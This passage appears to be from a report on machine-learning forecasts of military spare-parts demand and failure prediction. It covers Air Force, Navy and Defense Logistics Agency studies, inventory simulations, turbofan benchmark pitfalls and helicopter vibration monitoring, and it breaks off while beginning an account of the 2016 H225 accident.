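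The P90 loss matters most to someone filling a spares kit. The network improved on the Poisson model's P90 loss by 16%, but the static model with negative binomial sizes did 2% better than the network. Türkmen and colleagues conclude that their networks gave better forecast distributions for these parts. That holds for the P50 loss, where the best network led by less than 1%, but not for the P90 loss. Most of the improvement came from allowing for very large requests, which does not require a neural network.

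The same networks did much better on 2,503 car parts from a US company, with a P90 loss 19% lower than the best simple model's. Request sizes varied less than in the Royal Air Force data, and demand came about every three months instead of every nine. On another set of car parts, with only 18 months of training data, the networks did 8% worse than the best simple model. Türkmen and colleagues did not tune the networks for any of these datasets, and each test used a single period at the end of the records. Newer models might do better, but a result for one fleet's parts may not hold for another's.

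### The A-10C experiment

In the A-10C study published in January 2024, Zhang and colleagues used historical records of part failures to compare several machine-learning models with the Air Force's existing software. The software made poor predictions for many parts. The learned model made better ones, and according to RAND's summary it was "much more cost effective", but the summary doesn't give the size of the error or the saving.

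Zhang and colleagues also updated the existing prediction process with data, and its performance came close to that of the learned model. Much of the learned model's advantage therefore seems to have come from better use of the records rather than from the learning method. Suppose the software uses an average of two pump failures a month, but recent records show four. Correcting the average while keeping the Poisson formula raises the number of spares needed for about 98% coverage from five to eight. Either a learned model or an analyst with a spreadsheet might find this error.

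Updating the averages would also be easier to implement, because the Air Force could keep its formula and would not have to choose and maintain a model for each part. RAND found that learned models improved predictions only in some cases, and recommended extending the experiment to all aircraft part by part. It advised using AI in the kit calculation only to predict failures (see the account of the Aircraft Sustainability Model above). More than two years later, DefenseScoop reported that most of the Air Force's AI work in this area was still experimental.

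### Navy generator parts

The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) buys and stores most of the consumable items the US forces use, including many repair parts. It asked LMI, the developer of the Aircraft Sustainability Model, whether machine learning on maintenance records could improve its forecasts. *Forecasting Parts Demand Using Service Data and Machine Learning* (Posadas, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

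Posadas and colleagues chose the generator converter unit of the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter, one of the components most responsible for grounding the aircraft. Units had ordered 1,419 different parts for it between 2009 and 2018. Only 330 of these parts both had orders on more than two days and were forecast by the DLA. Of the 330, 271 had no orders on over 99% of days, and the models forecast almost no demand for them. The error figures for these 271 parts looked excellent, but the researchers considered the forecasts useless.

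They then kept only the 11 parts with orders on at least a tenth of days. They tested five time-series methods on these parts, including moving averages and exponential smoothing, and seven learned models, including gradient-boosted trees and random forests, which average many decision trees. Every method had to forecast demand eight months ahead, to allow for the DLA's long lead times. The test covered April 2017 to November 2018.

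The time-series methods were more accurate than the learned models for nine of the 11 parts. The best time-series method for each part missed by an average of 8.3 units per four weeks across all 11 parts, and the best learned model by 9.9. For the part with the most orders, exponential smoothing missed by 11.4 units and the best learned model by 13.7. Nearly all the forecasts underestimated demand.

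Both sets of errors are probably smaller than they would be in real use, because Posadas and colleagues tuned the time-series methods on the same months they used for testing and picked the best of several versions of each learned model by its errors. A planner would have to choose a method before seeing the demand. The comparison also doesn't show whether any of the methods would beat the DLA's own forecasts, which cover orders from depots, not operating units.

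Forecasting the amount of maintenance worked better. Mechanics carried out about 1,200 maintenance actions on the generator units every four weeks, so there was plenty of data. A random forest's average error was 137 actions, 31% lower than that of the best time-series method, a moving average. Posadas and colleagues suggest forecasting the number of jobs first and then multiplying by the number of parts each job normally needs.

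There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the researchers chose training data that included an earlier shift in the number of jobs, and all the models did much worse when they left that shift out. Second, they didn't test the step from forecasting jobs to forecasting parts. If a kind of repair needs a new pump once in 200 jobs, an accurate forecast of the jobs still leaves most of the uncertainty about demand for the pump.

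### Official accuracy figures

The DLA's ordinary published forecast was about 47% accurate in fiscal 2024, according to Bella (2026) in *Transforming defense logistics planning*, an article on the agency's website. Using past demand as the forecast was 50% accurate. The agency's forecasts also ran 15% too high overall.

The Defense Logistics Agency uses five statistical methods, each based on a single variable such as past demand. About 80% of its five million items average no demand in a year, and suppliers take more than six months to deliver 70% of the items it stocks. Even so, Shelton (2025) reported that the agency was aiming for 85% accuracy by fiscal 2026.

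The military services also send the DLA their own forecasts, which were 20% accurate in fiscal 2021, according to the Department of Defense inspector general's *Audit of the Reliability of Army Spare Parts Forecasts* (2023). The Army forecast $339 million of orders and placed $284 million, so its total was only 19% too high. But its forecasts were $202 million too high for some parts and $148 million too low for others, so about half the value of its orders was missing from the forecasts.

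The Army did not use learned models for these forecasts. Its software multiplied the number of planned overhauls by the quantity of each part listed for an overhaul, and some of the largest errors came from those inputs. The Anniston depot forecast that it would need 415 shock absorber housings for Abrams tanks and ordered 232. Staff later found that a fault in the parts list had multiplied the forecast by nine. Another depot forecast 283 sheaths for Blackhawk rotor blades and ordered 77. Managers had cut the overhaul programme by 68 blades, which explains only a third of the difference.

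The Department of Defense OIG could not establish the causes of most errors because the software kept no record of the data behind old forecasts. The lack of records would also hamper anyone developing a learned model, who needs to know what information planners had when they made each forecast. The auditors recommended that the services and the DLA consider removing items from joint forecasting if they could not improve the accuracy of those items' forecasts. By 2026, according to Bella, customers' forecasts still added value to only a quarter of the DLA's statistical forecasts.

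The DLA's machine-learning work has produced modest gains so far. In July 2025 the agency revived a 2019 project that used a neural network, trained on each item's characteristics, to combine several forecasting methods. In simulations on 50,000 items, the original project raised average accuracy by 3.5% and cut the cost of overestimating demand by $102 million. If the 3.5% means percentage points, the same gain today would raise the published forecast's accuracy from 47% to about 50%, the accuracy of using past demand as the forecast. The comparison is rough because the 2019 sample may have differed from the agency's stock as a whole.

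The Army began sharing its internal records of parts used on Bradley fighting vehicles with the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA). These records show steady use that the DLA would otherwise see as occasional bulk orders. In simulations, using the records raised forecast accuracy by 8% for parts in frequent demand, but almost 80% of the items showed no improvement. In July 2025, the agency changed its plans for the parts that benefited.

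Learned models may be more useful for forecasting lead times. Bella reports an estimate that a random forest trained on ten years of DLA purchases will reduce the error in predicted lead times by 32 days. In March 2025 the agency changed 165,000 lead times based on the model's recommendations, though managers did not accept all of them. If demand for a pump is half a unit a month, a 32-day error changes the stock needed by only about half a pump, but it changes the stock needed of a heavily used part by much more.

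### When a learned model does better

Even a model that knew the exact average demand for every part would make errors, because the timing of requests is partly random. Suppose accuracy means 100% minus the total absolute error as a share of total demand. If requests follow a Poisson distribution, knowing the average allows at most the following accuracy:

| Average requests per period | Highest expected accuracy |
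|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 28 | 85% |
| 100 | 92% |

By this definition, a part needs about 28 requests per period before 85% accuracy is possible. The DLA may calculate accuracy differently, and forecasting over longer periods makes the target easier to reach. But for a part with one request every two months, no method can score better on this measure than always forecasting zero unless it has some information about when requests will come.

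A learned model can therefore beat a good average if demand follows a pattern that the average misses, or if the model has other useful data, such as overhaul schedules, planned flying hours or the condition of the parts in service. It also needs enough past requests to learn how these relate to demand. The car parts seem to have met these conditions, with a 19% improvement, while the Royal Air Force parts did not. For the Navy's generator parts, the learned models did about 20% worse than simple methods at forecasting orders. They did 31% better at forecasting maintenance actions, which were far more frequent, with favourable training data.

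These comparisons also depend on how good the simple method is. A learned model can look impressive when it replaces an outdated failure rate, but the A-10C experiment suggests that updating the rate would bring most of the same benefit. For rarely requested parts with only a demand history, a learned model will probably improve the forecast by a few per cent at best, and it may do worse than the simple method.

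## Does a more accurate forecast keep more equipment working?

A forecast affects equipment only through the stock that planners buy because of it. In a comparison of 38 forecasting methods, published in September 2026, stock based on the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders completely, apparently because many of their forecasts were too low. The result depended on the pattern of demand and on how planners chose their safety stock.

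### How a forecast sets the stock target

Under an order-up-to rule, a planner reviews each part at regular intervals and orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a target. The Royal Air Force used a rule of this type when Teunter and Duncan (2006), in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand*, studied its slow-moving parts. The textbook formula for the target, *S*, is:

S = m(L + R) + z × s × √(L + R)

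- *m* is the forecast of average demand per month.
- *L* is the lead time in months.
- *R* is the number of months between reviews.
- *s* is the standard deviation of monthly demand, which measures how much demand varies around its average.
- *z* is the safety factor. If demand follows a normal distribution, 0.84 gives an 80% chance of covering it and 1.28 gives 90%.

The first term covers the average demand until the next order can arrive, and the second is the safety stock. Suppose a base needs an average of 0.5 pumps a month, with *s* = 1, *z* = 0.84, a six-month lead time and monthly reviews. The target is 3.5 + 2.2, or about 5.7 pumps. If a model forecasts 0.3 pumps a month instead, the target falls to 2.1 + 2.2, or about 4.3. The planner still expects an 80% chance of covering demand, but the true chance is 62%.

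The lower forecast may still look more accurate, for the same reason that a forecast of zero can. If the base requests three pumps at once every six months, a monthly forecast of 0.3 has a mean absolute error of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the correct average of 0.5.

### Repairs that need many parts

A job that needs 50 parts can't be finished if one is missing. If each part is in stock 98% of the time, and shortages are independent, all 50 will be in stock only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). To complete 80% of such jobs, a unit would need each part in stock about 99.6% of the time.

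Several parts can run short together, for example when they are in the same late delivery. The shortages then fall on the same jobs, so more of the other jobs can go ahead than if the shortages were independent. Even so, a 98% fill rate for individual parts is a poor guide to how many repairs a unit can finish. The complete-order fill rate, a stricter measure, counts an order only if every item in it is available, so a surplus of one part does not make up for a shortage of another.

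### Accuracy and service in 20,330 orders

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) used this measure to test forecasts on the records of a company that supplies spare parts under contract. All three work at Singapore Management University, and Chin also works at ST Logistics. They do not name the company or say whether its customer is military. About 70% of the monthly demand figures were zero.

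Chin and colleagues ran 38 forecasting methods, ranging from moving averages to pretrained networks, on 69 months of records. They turned each forecast into stock targets with the formula above, using a six-month lead time, monthly reviews and the same *z* for every method. They then replayed 20,330 real orders for parts belonging to 41 fleets of equipment. Each replay began with every part at its target level. If any item in an order was short, the whole order failed and took nothing from stock.

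The ranking by accuracy and the ranking by complete orders had a correlation of −0.555 (95% range −0.78 to −0.26), where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The correlation stayed negative at every service target Chin and colleagues tried, from 70% to 95%. Some of the 38 methods were close variants of each other, so the team repeated the comparison with one method from each of eight families. The correlation was then −0.88, but this result is less certain because it is based on only eight methods.

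| Method | Error score (lower is better) | Orders filled completely | Stock relative to repeating last month's demand | Fleets with at least 80% of orders complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 | 12% |
| Chronos-Bolt (small) | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 | 2% |
| TimesFM | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 | 2% |
| Repeat last month's demand | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 | 15% |
| Moirai | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 | 54% |
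| Croston | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 | 88% |
| ADIDA | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 | 93% |

Moirai is a pretrained network, like Chronos and TimesFM. ADIDA is a simpler method that adds up demand over longer periods before forecasting it.

TimesFM's error score was less than a third of Croston's, but stock planned from its forecasts filled 54% of orders, compared with 86% for Croston's. Forecast bias helps explain the difference. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's forecasts for a year exceeded demand by an average of 8.9 units per part, while TimesFM's fell short by 8.3. More than half of Croston's absolute error came from months when nobody requested the part. Overforecasting in those months worsens its accuracy score but leaves stock for later requests.

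Croston's method also held 3.8 times as much stock as TimesFM, so much of its better service would have come from the company paying for extra stock. TimesFM used its small stock rather efficiently. The weighted moving average had the best error score in the test and held 2.6 times as much stock as TimesFM, but it filled only one or two more orders in every hundred. Forecasting too high does not guarantee good service either. Moirai held nearly as much stock as Croston's method, but the share of orders it filled was 14 percentage points lower, which suggests that more of its surplus was in the wrong parts.

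### Correcting a low forecast

Chin and colleagues then looked inside Chronos-2, a newer version of Amazon's model, for a cause of the low forecasts. Before forecasting, Chronos-2 rescales each part's history by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If a part has no requests in most months, its mean is close to zero. The pump's mean is 0.5, for example, although every request is for three.

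Chin and colleagues replaced the mean and standard deviation with values calculated only from the months with some demand. This changes the pump's mean to three and requires no retraining.

| Result | Original Chronos-2 | Corrected Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, pooled across parts | 0.831 | 0.948 |
| Average bias over six months, in units per part | −2.52 | −0.10 |
| Months with demand in which stock met all of it, at a 90% target | 77.5% | 92.0% |
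| Orders filled completely | 54% | 63% |
| Fleets with at least 80% of orders complete | 5% | 15% |

The correction made the error score 14% worse but removed almost all of the bias. Service improved much more for individual parts than for complete orders, as expected, because one missing item fails the whole order. The corrected model reached 63%, which only matched the result of repeating last month's demand and was far below Croston's method. Chin and colleagues tried 31 ways of retraining Chronos-2 for the company's parts, and none made it more accurate than the original.

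### Where the effect weakens or reverses

Using the same safety factor, *z*, for every method isolates the effect of the forecast, but a sensible planner would raise *z* for a method that forecasts too low. When Chin and colleagues chose the *z* that minimised each method's cost, the correlation weakened from −0.555 to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). When they chose the *z* that maximised each method's service, the correlation was −0.384 and still significant.

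Even at the largest *z* tested, TimesFM and the weighted moving average filled only 57% to 63% of orders, while the methods that forecast too high filled 97% or 98%. One possible reason for the low rates is that the formula multiplies *z* by each method's own estimate of *s*. If a method underestimates how much demand varies, a larger *z* adds little safety stock.

The effect also varied with the data. The Royal Air Force parts described earlier and the retail dataset had no records of multi-item orders, so Chin and colleagues measured service part by part. The correlation was then −0.582 for the company's parts, −0.173 for a sample of the Royal Air Force parts and +0.359 for Walmart's retail sales. Demand was even rarer for the Royal Air Force parts than for the company's, so rarity alone can't explain the reversal. The methods' biases were also more evenly balanced on the Royal Air Force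 parts. In the retail test period, only about 5% of months had no sales, and the more accurate methods generally gave better service.

### Other comparisons of error and inventory

Retail studies give more reason to value accuracy. Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used daily Walmart food sales in California and assumed that a shortage costs five times as much as a leftover. The cheapest method, a neural network, cost 18.7% less than repeating the previous day's sales and raised the fill rate from 53% to 63%. A second network had smaller errors but cost slightly more. It became the cheaper of the two when a shortage cost only twice as much as a leftover. The study simulated ordering exactly the forecast each day, with no safety stock, which is very different from buying pumps six months ahead.

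Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, simulated several stocking policies on data from the same retailer. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing a sale. When lost sales cost more, the best forecasting method was not always the most accurate, especially for products with intermittent demand. A shortage that grounds an aircraft is usually an extremely costly one. However, they found this mismatch mainly when lead times were short, which is uncommon for military parts.

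Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, simulated truck parts in 48 scenarios. Gradient-boosted trees had an average absolute error of 0.43, against 0.52 for Croston's method, but Croston's total cost was about 10% lower. A random forest matched the boosted trees on error and came within about 1% of Croston's cost, so a learned model can do well on both. Within scenarios, the average correlation between absolute error and cost was only −0.16. The simulation gave every part the same price and lead time, but these vary in real fleets.

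Teunter and Duncan had found the same problem much earlier, in records of 5,000 Royal Air Force parts from 1997 to 2002. Always forecasting zero gave the smallest errors but the worst service. Croston-type methods came closest to the intended service level, but at first every method fell short of it.

Teunter and Duncan traced much of the shortfall to the formula. A base orders a part because someone has just requested it, so each lead time begins with a request. For the pump, the formula multiplies six months by 0.5 pumps a month, giving an expected demand of three. If the first month's request is for three pumps, the expected total is 3 + 5 × 0.5, or 5.5. This adjustment brought service much closer to the target without changing the forecasting method.

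Their test did not compare how much stock each method needed. Eaves and Kingsman (2004), in *Forecasting for the ordering and stock-holding of spare parts*, made that comparison using Royal Air Force data. The corrected version of Croston's method needed significantly less stock, by value, to reach a given level of service. Teunter and Duncan criticised this comparison because it raised stocks until every request was met, which no real supply system achieves, and because it ignored each method's estimate of how much demand varies.

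### What to measure instead of error alone

An evaluator can replay past demand through the unit's actual stocking rules and record the level of service and the amount of stock. The evaluator can then compare how many orders each forecasting method fills with the same amount of stock, or how much stock each needs to reach the same level of service. Each method should have its own safety factor, chosen using earlier records than those used for the test. Otherwise, a method may perform better only because a shared factor happens to suit its bias.

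Checking forecasts for bias is a useful early test because it requires no simulation. Chin and colleagues suggest flagging any method that has a low error but whose forecasts add up to less than demand, though they still advise replaying real orders before deployment. Developers can also tune forecasts to meet demand without excess stock rather than to minimise error, as Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019) propose in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*.

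The DLA has stopped forecasting some items individually. In January 2013 it adopted PNG, a program from LMI for parts with rare or highly variable demand. For a rarely requested part, PNG sets the reorder level by multiplying the peak past demand by a factor that depends on price. If the peak was eight pumps and the factor is 50%, the agency reorders when stock falls to four. The program simulates thousands of possible settings against random surges in demand. Managers then choose among combinations of stock value, customer waiting time and the number of purchases that staff must process.

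Bachman and Carroll (2015), in *PNG*, illustrate the choice with a group of items worth $435 million and an average wait of 14 days. One setting would cut the stock by 13% and the wait by 9%, while another would cut the stock by 5% and the wait by 22%. They reported that after two years, the availability of the affected items had risen by four percentage points and excess stock had fallen by $600 million. A later article by the developers, *PNG* (2016), reported savings of nearly $400 million a year. These are before-and-after figures from the developer and its customer, so other changes at the agency may account for part of the gain.

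Filling orders for parts does not by itself keep equipment working. A common measure of aircraft availability is the mission capable rate, the percentage of time an aircraft can perform at least one of its missions. According to GAO, the F-35's rate fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. GAO had earlier identified a lack of spare parts and heavy reliance on contractors among the programme's problems. To estimate how a forecast affects availability, an evaluator has to know which missing parts ground an aircraft and how often mechanics can take those parts from another one.

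Even a well-chosen part may not help if nobody can find it or fit it. *Neglect With the Old, In With the New* (Schwartz, Dawoodani and Di Stasio, 2026) attributes poor US readiness partly to shortages of maintainers, ageing depots and deferred maintenance. It also cites an audit of ten Navy ships whose spare-parts records were 83% to 95% accurate, below the required 98%. A change in the mission capable rate after a service adopts a new model is therefore weak evidence about the forecasts. The evaluator also needs to compare units using the model with similar units that kept the old method, or at least account for changes in staffing, funding and flying hours.

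### Why a unit can't simply carry more

If low forecasts cause shortages, planners could raise every forecast. Chin and colleagues tested this on 500 parts by doubling TimesFM's forecasts. The share of months in which stock met all demand rose from 64% to 72%, but the total value of the stock roughly tripled.

The DLA also has excess stock and shortages at the same time. Its forecasts tend to be too high, yet Bella reports that about 20% of its items have too little stock for the demand, another 20% have too much, and only 60% are adequately planned. Peltz, Cox and colleagues (2015) report in *Improving DLA Supply Chain Agility* that between 2005 and 2013 the agency disposed of about $1 billion of stock a year, while items with sudden increases in demand had long shortages.

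A deployed unit also has limited space. Suppose it has room for eight spares, split between two equally bulky parts, and needs an average of two of each before resupply. If it packs four of each, it has a 90% chance of covering every request, assuming that demand follows a Poisson distribution. If a model wrongly doubles the forecast for the first part, the planner will pack five of that part and three of the other, and the chance falls to 84%, although the unit still carries eight spares. If the model doubles both forecasts, the planner will still pack four of each, and the chance stays at 90%.

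Faster resupply can reduce the stock a unit needs to carry. Peltz and colleagues recommend shorter lead times, better-sized orders and earlier notice from customers about changes that will affect demand. In the pump example, cutting the lead time from six months to three lowers the stock target from 5.7 to 3.7 without reducing the chance of covering demand, even if the forecast doesn't improve.

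## How reliably can a model tell that a machine is about to fail?

A model can predict which aircraft will need a new pump only if the developing fault changes something a sensor measures, early enough for maintainers to act. Vibration monitoring on helicopters has caught damaged bearings before they broke, but in 2016 it did not detect a crack that destroyed a gearbox in flight.

### Methods of prediction

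The simplest method is a threshold, where software raises an alarm when a reading, such as a pump's vibration, exceeds a fixed limit. Most of its mistakes come from differences between healthy machines, because a limit high enough for a naturally rough pump will miss early damage in a smooth one. False alarms also add up when there are many readings. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution, a limit three standard deviations above the average flags about one in 740 of them. A healthy aircraft that records 100 indicators once per flight and flies 20 times a month produces 2,000 readings, which would trigger nearly three false alarms a month.

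A trend alarm compares each machine with its own past readings, so many of the differences between machines don't affect it. But it needs some history, and a repair or a new sensor can shift the readings enough to trigger it.

Anomaly detection considers many readings together. Developers train a model on data from healthy machines, and the model scores how unusual each new set of readings is. For example, a pump temperature that is normal in a climb may be abnormal at idle, and a limit on temperature alone can't tell the two cases apart. The method needs no examples of failure, which is a great advantage when failures are rare. The CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, began studying this kind of learning for helicopters in 1993 because it doubted that people could thoroughly examine the growing volume of vibration data. It was still working on the problem in *Intelligent Management of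 Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012).

Hot weather or a new type of mission can cause an unusual reading even when there is no fault. An anomaly score also doesn't show how long the part has left. If the training data include readings from pumps with unnoticed damage, the model will treat those readings as normal.

Classification is the narrower task of estimating the probability that a machine will fail within a set period, such as a pump within 30 days, from its recent readings and maintenance history. To train the model, developers label each past record "yes" if the pump failed within the next 30 days and "no" if it didn't. A pump that failed on day 31 is therefore labeled "no", although its readings may look the same as those of one that failed on day 30. Censored records, such as that of a pump removed in working order on day 10, have no correct label. Developers who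 label them all "no" train the model to treat some worn pumps as safe. Most scoring methods also count a warning on the last day before failure as a success, even if a new pump takes six months to arrive.

Survival models can use censored records, as described earlier. Their output is a curve, S(t), giving the probability that a part lasts beyond age *t*. For a part that has reached age *t*, the chance of failing in the next *h* hours is:

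1 − S(t + h) / S(t)

The ten pumps in the earlier example failed at a constant rate of one per 2,100 hours, so each pump has a 2.4% chance of failing in the next 50 hours. A common extension multiplies the failure rate by a factor that depends on sensor readings. If high vibration doubles the rate, the chance rises to 4.7%. These figures help a planner decide how many pumps to stock, but they seldom identify which pump is about to fail. The model can also be wrong if the factor changes with age, for example if vibration matters much more in an old pump than in a new one.

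Remaining-useful-life regression uses a sequence of sensor readings to estimate how many hours or flights a machine has left. Training the model requires data from many machines that ran until they failed. Early in a machine's life there may be no sign of wear, so the model can do little better than give the average life. A model with a small average error can also still make dangerous individual errors. If a pump has 10 hours left, an estimate of 30 hours could lead to a failure in flight, while an estimate of zero wastes only 10 hours of use.

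### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 parts, of which 10 will fail next month. A model detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of healthy parts. It flags eight of the failing parts, but also about 50 of the 990 healthy ones. Only eight of its roughly 58 warnings are right, a precision of about 14%.

| Share of healthy parts flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
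|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1 | 89% |

To match the 95% that one airline claims for its prompts, this model could flag only about one healthy part in 2,350.

Warnings can be useful even when their precision is low. With the costs used earlier, $20,000 for an early replacement and $2 million for a failure in flight, replacing all 58 flagged parts would cost about $1.2 million and prevent $16 million of damage. A remote unit with only one spare couldn't do that, but it could inspect the flagged parts first. If the inspection confirms 90% of real faults and clears 90% of healthy parts, about 12 parts remain, seven of them faulty. This assumes the inspection and the model make unrelated mistakes. Two failures that the model missed, and probably a third that the inspection missed, would still occur.

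Accuracy, the share of all parts classified correctly, is a poor measure for choosing a model to predict rare failures. The model in the example is 95% accurate, while one that never gives a warning is 99% accurate. *Validating Machine-learned Diagnostic Classifiers in Safety Critical Applications with Imbalanced Populations* (Wade, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) reports that healthy records in US Army aviation data can outnumber faulty ones by 100 to one or more. The team, from the Army and Honeywell, simulated the problem with humans representing healthy gearboxes and zombies representing faulty ones.

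The alarm threshold was set in four ways, each maximising a different score. When humans greatly outnumbered zombies, the average detection rate ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, depending on the score. The threshold that maximised accuracy tended to classify everyone as human. The threshold that maximised the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, produced detection rates above 90% only once there were almost as many zombies as humans.

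The Army had already compared tens of thousands of learned gearbox models, and its engineers preferred a score called informedness, the detection rate minus the share of healthy cases flagged. The model in the example scores 80% − 5%, or 75 points. But informedness does not account for how rare failures are. A model that detects 85% of failures and flags 8% of healthy parts scores 77 points, but in this fleet it would give 30 more false warnings than the first model and catch, on average, half a failure more.

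### Tests on NASA's simulated engines

Researchers often test predictions of remaining life on C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofans, the jet engines used on airliners. It records sensor readings once per operating cycle, roughly a flight. Models train on engines recorded until failure, then estimate how many cycles remained for test engines whose records stop earlier. *Time-Series Retrieval for Grounding Multimodal Language Models in Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) uses this setup to test whether language models can do the task.

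In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) used the simplest part of C-MAPSS, which has 100 engines, one operating condition and one type of fault. Their network explained 86% of the variation in remaining life, with a typical error of about 15 cycles on a scale capped at 125. It also sorted engines into four stages of wear with 84% accuracy, though always answering "healthy" would have scored roughly 60%. A simpler network trained separately for each task did equally well.

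The scale stops at 125 because researchers usually cap the target, as *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) does. An engine with 300 cycles left counts as having 125. The cap is reasonable because a healthy engine shows little sign of when it will fail, but it makes the test easier. In the data that Shamim and colleagues used, the correct answer is exactly 125 for about 39% of cycles.

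NASA's newer N-CMAPSS dataset is more realistic and contains full flight records, which give researchers more choices about how to prepare the data. These choices affect the scores, so results from two models with different settings may not be comparable. *CruiseBench* (2026) therefore fixes the stage of flight, the amount of data reduction and the cap.

### Why benchmark scores overstate field performance

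*Rethinking Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Scarce Time Series Data* (2025) notes that all the training engines in both NASA datasets, and the test engines in N-CMAPSS, have complete histories up to failure. A military fleet has few such histories, because mechanics replace important parts before they fail. Shamim and colleagues also tried the network on two smaller public datasets, each from a single test rig. On both, its life estimates were slightly worse than always predicting the average.

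Each part of C-MAPSS also has only one or two types of fault, and every engine wears continuously until it fails, according to *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations* (2026). A model tested on these engines never has to recognise a type of fault it wasn't trained on, or tell a failing engine from one with a faulty sensor. Since every engine is approaching failure, the test also reveals little about how many false alarms the model would raise in a mostly healthy fleet.

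Leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data, can inflate scores much further. Models usually learn from short windows of readings, such as cycles 1 to 30, 2 to 31 and 3 to 32. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 readings. If a developer assigns windows to training and test sets at random, the training set will contain a near copy of almost every test window.

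Shamim and colleagues tested how the split between training and test data affects accuracy, using the same network and the same vibration data from a bearing that ran until it failed. When they split windows of the recording at random, the network identified the stage of wear with 99.9% accuracy. When they first divided the recording into separate blocks, so that no reading appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy fell to 30%, about the same as guessing.

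Even with separate blocks, data from one turbofan engine could apparently fall in both the training and test sets, because each block covered about 150 cycles and the average engine lasted 206. A model might then recognise an engine by its individual characteristics instead of its wear. Keeping all of a machine's data in the same set prevents this, as NASA's original division into training and test engines does. A military developer should also test on later months than those used for training, since the model will have to predict the future.

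Few comparable figures exist for real military fleets. In 2022, GAO found that the US services had examples of failures that predictive maintenance may have prevented, but generally lacked metrics to evaluate its results. Older helicopter trials and accident investigations provide more detail.

### Vibration monitoring on helicopters

Helicopters carry health and usage monitoring systems, which measure vibration in the engines, gearboxes and shafts. Software reduces each signal to condition indicators, numbers that tend to rise with particular kinds of damage. Norway made vibration monitoring mandatory for larger offshore helicopters in 2005.

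The systems have caught serious faults. *Condition monitoring and failure analysis* (Symonds, 2005) describes a British military Chinook whose data indicated a damaged bearing in the engine transmission. Specialists examined the bearing and found a fracture beneath the surface of a roller, which would probably have destroyed the transmission. One case doesn't show how often the systems detect faults, however, and false alarms are a persistent problem. Leoni, Palman and Tanelli, from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the manufacturer Leonardo, say the high false-alarm rate limits the systems' ability to prevent accidents.

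*Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Autotrend Evaluation Report* (Wade, Pipe and Krick, 2011) describes a US Army trial on Apache helicopters that compared the Army's fixed thresholds with software that looks for changes in each component's data. The researchers counted both false alarms and missed faults. They could not confirm whether some of the new software's alerts were correct, so they reported a best and a worst case.

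| Result | Fixed thresholds | Trend software, best case | Trend software, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 9 | 37 | 33 |
| Faults missed | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The fixed thresholds detected only a quarter of the faults, but because their precision was 90%, a maintainer who saw only the alarms would have thought the system excellent. The trend software also gave alerts earlier, by an average of 15 or 27 days depending on the type of alert.

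The trend software would probably perform worse in ordinary use than in the trial, because the Army selected the data from 29 aircraft, the software's developer took part, and the team adjusted the settings during the trial. The list of faults also seems to include some that the trend software found first, so a fault that neither method noticed would not count as missed. According to the report, the trial did not prove the software's miss rate, but there is potential for maintenance credit, which is approval to replace an inspection with monitoring.

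Proving a very low miss rate is practically impossible. The Army's design standard at the time called for a miss rate as low as one in a million, depending on how critical the failure was. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate from experience alone would require detecting about three million real faults in a row. The trial used a target of 10%, which would require detecting about 30 in a row.

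In *Measurement of Vibration Transfer Functions to Inform Machine Learning Based HUMS Diagnostics*, Wade, Ngo and colleagues (2016) measured how vibration travels through a helicopter's structure and used machine learning to build new fault indicators. These outperformed conventional indicators and met the Army's criteria for classifying faults on board aircraft.

Even a correct indicator may leave little time to act. In December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92A lost yaw control, its ability to hold its heading, at a North Sea platform after a tail rotor bearing failed. The monitoring system had recorded readings above their limits the day before. An engineer downloaded the data overnight and noticed an anomaly, but did not identify those readings, according to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR, West Franklin wellhead platform, North Sea*, a summary of the British investigation.

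AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018) reports that a bearing in an S-92 helicopter failed four flight hours after the damage became detectable. The operator downloaded data every five flight hours, although the rules required it only every 25. If damage is equally likely to become detectable at any point between downloads, the chance of a download before the failure is 80% with a five-hour interval and 16% with a 25-hour interval. A test that scores the model on complete recordings would count a detection in both cases, even if the data would have been downloaded too late.

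### The 2016 H225 accident

On 29 April 2016, the main rotor of an Airbus H225, then called the EC 225 LP, came off in flight near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. The helicopter was a civil one carrying oil workers, but the type also has military versions. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident near Turøy* (2018) traced the accident to a fatigue crack in one of the eight planet gears that circle a central gear in the second stage of the main gearbox.

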